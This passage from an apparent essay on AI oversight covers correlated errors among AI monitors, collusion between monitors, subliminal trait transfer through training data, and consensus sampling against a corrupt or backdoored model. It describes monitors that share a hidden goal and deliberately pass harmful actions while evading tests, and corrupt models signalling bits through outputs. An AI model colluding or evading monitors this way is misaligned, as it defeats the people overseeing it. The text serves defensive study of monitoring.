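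The definition compares a detailed model $M$ of the individual members with a simpler model $M^*$ of the group. One rule, $\tau$, translates what the members do into what the group does, and another, $\omega$, translates a change $y$ in the members' circumstances into a change in the group's. In simplified notation, the condition is

$$P_{M;\,y}\big(\tau(V)\big) = P_{M^*;\,\omega(y)}\big(V^*\big),$$

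where $V$ and $V^*$ are the outcomes in the two models. Changing the members' circumstances and then summarising the result must give the same predictions as making the corresponding change to the group directly.

A shared goal isn't enough to meet this condition. In one of their examples, two agents with the same goal each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1, but two separate agents can get stuck at 0 because neither gains by switching alone. If each instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1, and the pair counts as one agent. Two monitors that would prefer to collude could similarly get stuck at honest reporting.

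A group can also act as a single agent when its members don't share a goal. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who disagreed about pollution and voted on how much their country should emit. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tested how well a model that treated each country as one agent predicted the new emissions. Compared with a forecast that ignored the changes, the model's error was 88.6 percent lower when the median vote decided and 95 percent lower under a rule that charges voters for their effect on others. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, its error was 9.3 percent higher. Collective agency can therefore be a matter of degree, and it depends on how a group combines its members' choices.

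They also prove that a group can't be an agent in any meaningful sense if no member's decision rule would change with the circumstances and the group model keeps all the information on which the decision depends. Simple filters with fixed rules meet the first condition, but they could all still let the same harmful repair through. An overseer therefore can't treat the absence of a collective agent as proof of safety.

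In cryptography, the single adversary is a worst case to design for, not a claim about how corrupt parties behave. Jørgensen and colleagues' definition instead describes how a particular group behaves, and a group can meet it without its members sharing all their information.

In their separate sessions, Ana and Ben most closely resemble a pair of isolated provers. Modelling them as a single adversary is too strong because neither knows what the other has been asked, while modelling them as separate adversaries with unrelated plans is too weak. Focal points, superrationality and identical code can help them at most as much as a prior agreement would help such provers, and the test with the coloured network already allows for that. The Prisoner's contract and rewards for whistleblowing don't allow for this coordination, because they work only if each system treats its choice as separate from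 the other's.

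## Overseers that make the same mistakes

Two AI reviewers can also approve the same flawed repair because both overlook the flaw, which leaves the company as unprotected as if they had colluded. Most safeguards against collusion don't reduce such correlated errors. Separate sessions, paraphrased messages and rewards for whistleblowing counter deliberate cooperation, but these reviewers are already trying to find flaws.

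Suppose two monitors each miss a share $p$ of harmful actions. Let $r$ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. The share of harmful actions that both miss is

$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

The first term is the probability that both monitors would miss if their errors were independent, and the second is the excess over that. The excess is at most $p(1-p)$, because the two monitors can't both miss more often than either one misses.

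If each monitor misses 10 percent of actions, 1 percent get past both when $r = 0$, 5.5 percent when $r = 0.5$, and 10 percent when $r = 1$. An independent second monitor would catch 90 percent of the actions that the first one missed, but a second monitor with a correlation of 0.5 would catch only 45 percent of them.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Estimates of its reliability assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

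Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But on 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together, including two cases on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, there would have been about 127 such cases.

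Some of the programmers had made the same mistake. The task included checking whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is 0 degrees if that point is at an end and 180 degrees if it is between the other two, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Other programs failed on the same inputs because of mistakes that looked unrelated.

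Algirdas Avizienis, the method's leading proponent, and some of his former students objected that the experiment had used a casual programming process and too little testing, and said their own experiments had given different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' experiments, wherever failure rates were available. The critics had also counted identical mistakes in the code rather than failures on the same input, which are what defeat a vote. Meanwhile, a NASA group that included one of the critics had reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson with another set of programs.

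The reply also stresses that the original paper concluded only that failures were not independent for this one task, so reliability estimates that assume independence may be too optimistic. Extra versions still helped. Per million cases, a single program failed about 700 times on average, while a majority of three failed about 40 times. If failures had been independent, the majority would have failed about once.

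### How often language models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

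Random picking is a weak baseline, because exam questions often include one especially tempting wrong option. Some of this agreement may show only that the models are drawn to that option, as people might be. Whatever their cause, shared errors make a majority vote less reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. A client who could check disputed steps, as in refereed delegation, might recover many of the correct answers that were outvoted.

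Accurate models agree more often simply because both are usually right, so a fair measure has to correct for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

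Two independent monitors that each miss 10 percent of harmful actions would agree in this sense on 82 percent of them. If they actually agree on 91 percent, $\kappa$ is 0.5. When monitors have equal miss rates, $\kappa$ equals $r$. Goel and colleagues refine the measure so that it counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

Nine models then judged the free-text answers of 39 others. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after correcting for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

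Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. Kim and colleagues found the same trend in their data. Both results come mainly from multiple-choice tests, so they don't show how similar two models' mistakes would be in a long code review.

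Forecasting gives even higher figures, but they are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters who always answered "50 percent" would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

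### What a panel of judges is worth

Statisticians can express correlation as a loss of votes. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar r$, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar r}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6.

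The panel was right on 72.0 percent of the main set, and its best member on 71.8 percent. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Kohli chose to include many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors are matters of opinion. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss when models judged which of two answers was better. Ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and to only 2.9 on a dataset about safety.

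The average correlation between pairs of monitors doesn't show how often all of them fail at once. Suppose three monitors each miss 10 of 100 harmful actions, and any two of them share 4 misses. The correlation between each pair is then one third. All three monitors miss 4 of the same actions if every pair shares the same misses, but none if each pair shares different ones.

| Harmful actions out of 100 | Every pair shares the same 4 misses | Each pair shares a different 4 |
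|---|---|---|
| Missed by all three monitors | 4 | 0 |
| Missed by at least two monitors | 4 | 12 |

If one warning is enough to stop an action, the company is better off in the second case, where nothing gets past all three, but if it follows the majority, it is better off in the first. It can't tell from the pairwise correlations which case it is in.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general and measures it on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 maths questions, or 5.2 percent. Estimates based on pairwise correlations predicted only about 2 percent. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent, but even 3 percent is above the prediction.

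### Buying monitors from different developers

Using models from several developers may do little to prevent shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more when they were wrong, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points after controlling for other features such as accuracy. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had models estimate unknown quantities and found that those from the same family were not clearly more correlated than the rest. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

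Models from different developers can also have an undisclosed common origin. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may bring so little. They had 15 models judge true and false claims, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity with a simple classifier. If two monitors miss different shares, $p_1$ and $p_2$, the formula for joint misses becomes

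$$p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another kind of classifier it didn't fall at all. That share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so which two models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

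Making monitors more accurate often reduces joint misses more than making them more different. If two monitors each miss 10 percent of problems, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss the same problem 5.5 percent of the time. Halving the correlation lowers this to 3.3 percent, while halving both miss rates lowers it to 2.6 percent. A company that replaces a good monitor with a worse one to add diversity may end up with more joint misses.

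This arithmetic applies to ordinary mistakes. Using several model families also guards against a hidden aim that corrupts every copy of one model, and a small change in test-set correlation does not measure that benefit.

### A preference that passes through numbers

Overlapping training data is the obvious reason for shared errors, but models can also acquire a trait from data that doesn't appear to contain it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) re-examines it.

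1. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a student, another copy of the original model, on the remaining numbers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

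One proposed explanation is that a model's words and numbers are entangled, so that making "cat" more likely also makes certain unrelated numbers more likely. Training on those numbers would also make "cat" more likely. If this is right, training a model with different entanglements on the same numbers would not produce the same preference. A shared origin between models would therefore matter even when their developers' datasets have no text in common.

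Suppose a company trains two copies of one model as monitors, each on separate data, but a third copy generated both datasets. A habit of that third copy, such as trusting a certain style of code, might pass to both monitors even if no system intends it, and nobody reading the data would see the habit.

Nief and colleagues give reasons not to expect this effect routinely. It appeared when they used LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on how many weights were added and on the wording around the questions. In one version, the student named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when it received the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 12.9 percent when it received none. The rate before training was 8.9 percent. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, one of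 the models they tried.

A preference for an animal is also very different from a tendency to overlook security flaws. The experiments are a reason to record which model generated a monitor's training data, but they don't show that monitors pick up each other's blind spots through such data.

### Consensus sampling

An operator could also try to combine models so that a few bad ones do little harm. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a guarantee for this in the threshold form familiar from MPC. The guarantee applies when $s$ of the $k$ models are safe, meaning that each rarely produces an unsafe output for the request in question. Nobody needs to know which models are safe, and the others may do anything.

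Their method uses the probability that each model would have produced the output. It doesn't inspect the output itself, because some hidden messages and planted flaws provably can't be detected that way.

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and let it produce an output $y$.
2. Calculate how likely each of the $k$ models was to produce $y$.
3. Accept $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all $k$.
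4. If $y$ fails, start again. After $R$ failures, abstain.

Suppose three models propose software repairs. Models A and B are safe and C is corrupt, so $k = 3$ and $s = 2$.

| | Sound repair 1 | Sound repair 2 | Flawed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under A | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Likelihood under B | 40% | 59% | 1% |
| Likelihood under C | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Average of the two lowest | 22.5% | 22% | 1% |
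| Average of all three | 35% | 34.3% | 30.7% |
| Chance of acceptance | 64% | 64% | 3% |

A randomly chosen model would return the flawed repair 31 percent of the time. Consensus sampling with up to five attempts returns it 2.1 percent of the time and abstains 4.8 percent of the time. However often C proposes the flawed repair, consensus sampling almost always rejects it because neither A nor B is likely to propose it.

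The proof takes only a few steps. In any one attempt, the chance of drawing and accepting a particular output is exactly the average of its $s$ lowest likelihoods. That can't exceed its average likelihood under the $s$ safe models. Adding up over all unsafe outputs, each attempt returns one with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, the average risk of the safe models. With $R$ attempts,

$$P(\text{unsafe output}) \leq R\,\varepsilon.$$

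In the example the limit is 5 × 1 = 5 percent. This part holds for any $s$. To show that the method will usually give an answer, Kalai and colleagues also need a majority of the models to be safe and the safe models to overlap. The overlap $\Delta$ is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest likelihood that any safe model gives each one. The chance of abstaining is then at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{s}\right)^R.$$

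A and B overlap by 40 + 39 + 1 = 80 percent, so the limit after five attempts is 7.8 percent.

With $s = 1$, one safe model is enough to limit the risk, as under the one-honest-party assumption. But C could then block every answer by giving all sound repairs a likelihood of zero, much as one malicious party can abort an MPC protocol. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that sometimes returns one of the rejected outputs instead of abstaining.

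### What the guarantee takes for granted

The theorem doesn't require the safe models' errors to be independent, because $\varepsilon$ already includes the errors they share. If A and B both misunderstood a library and each proposed the flawed repair 30 percent of the time, the limit after five attempts would be 150 percent, which guarantees nothing. Consensus sampling protects against bad behaviour found in only a few models, so Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against a prompt that misleads every current model.

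Overlap is also hard to get in practice. Two models asked for a long program will rarely assign similar probabilities to the same text, even if both would write acceptable programs, and the overlap can shrink exponentially with length. Overlap is much larger for short, tightly specified answers. For a yes-or-no verdict, it just means that the models agree, so consensus sampling adds less to a committee of monitors than to a group of systems that write code.

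In a small experiment, Kalai and colleagues had three sources generate images for 30 prompts, with one source hiding a made-up credit card number in each of its images. Consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number, and when allowed four attempts, it never abstained. They call this a sanity check because the corrupt source gave its own images a likelihood of 100 percent, which made it easier to spot than a subtler source that stayed closer to the others.

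In general, the corrupt models can control at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits of each answer, or about 2.6 bits with five attempts. That is very little for sending a stolen document but enough to signal a single choice, and the bits add up over many requests.

### Measuring whether monitors differ

A company that has a set of actions known to be harmful can count how many of them its monitors miss together. If two monitors each miss 10 percent of 200 such actions, the company should expect both to miss about 2 of the same actions if their errors are independent and about 11 if the correlation is 0.5, so even a modest test can reveal a large overlap. It should count misses under the rule it will use in practice, whether that rule flags an action when a majority of monitors warn or when only one does, because the same monitors may suit one rule and not the other.

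Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that needs no labels. They show each model two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about the false one, so two models that each accept both share an error. For monitors, the claims could be that a repair can leak customer data and that it can't.

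This check gives only a lower limit on shared errors. Suppose two models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check finds those 6 errors but misses the other 4, because rejecting the true claim and accepting the false one looks the same to it as two correct verdicts. The more consistent a monitor is, the fewer of its errors the check can find. On the three harder datasets, it found between 5 and 39 percent of the shared errors in the verdicts that Gorbett and colleagues read from internal activity.

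Choosing models by measured diversity can help somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of models by a diversity score and compared them with equally capable groups. The selected groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct ones on nine. The largest reduction in wrong answers was 4.3 per 100 questions, on a very difficult exam, where the selected groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for oversight if a person can review the unanswered questions.

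### Failures that tests rarely contain

The measured overlap between overseers' mistakes applies to the kinds of cases in the test. The mistake about three points on a line made one of Knight and Leveson's programs fail 231 times in a million. The program had passed a set of 200 random tests, which had less than a 5 percent chance of exposing the mistake.

The same problem limits any claim that two monitors will almost never fail together. If they jointly miss none of 1,000 harmful actions, a company can be 95 percent confident that the joint miss rate is below about 0.3 percent. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million harmful actions with no joint misses, all resembling those it will face in practice. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly concluded that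 when software failures must be extremely rare, experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

Deliberate failures are even harder to measure because they don't have to resemble a monitor's ordinary mistakes. Suppose two monitors share a hidden goal, and one in a thousand harmful actions would advance it. Both monitors deliberately let all of those actions through. Each also misses 10 percent of the other harmful actions by mistake, independently of the other monitor. The overall correlation between their misses is then about 0.01, which no realistic test could distinguish from zero. A company that selected monitors for low correlation might well choose this pair.

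A test would expose the two monitors only if it included the kind of action they would deliberately let through and neither of them recognised it as a test.
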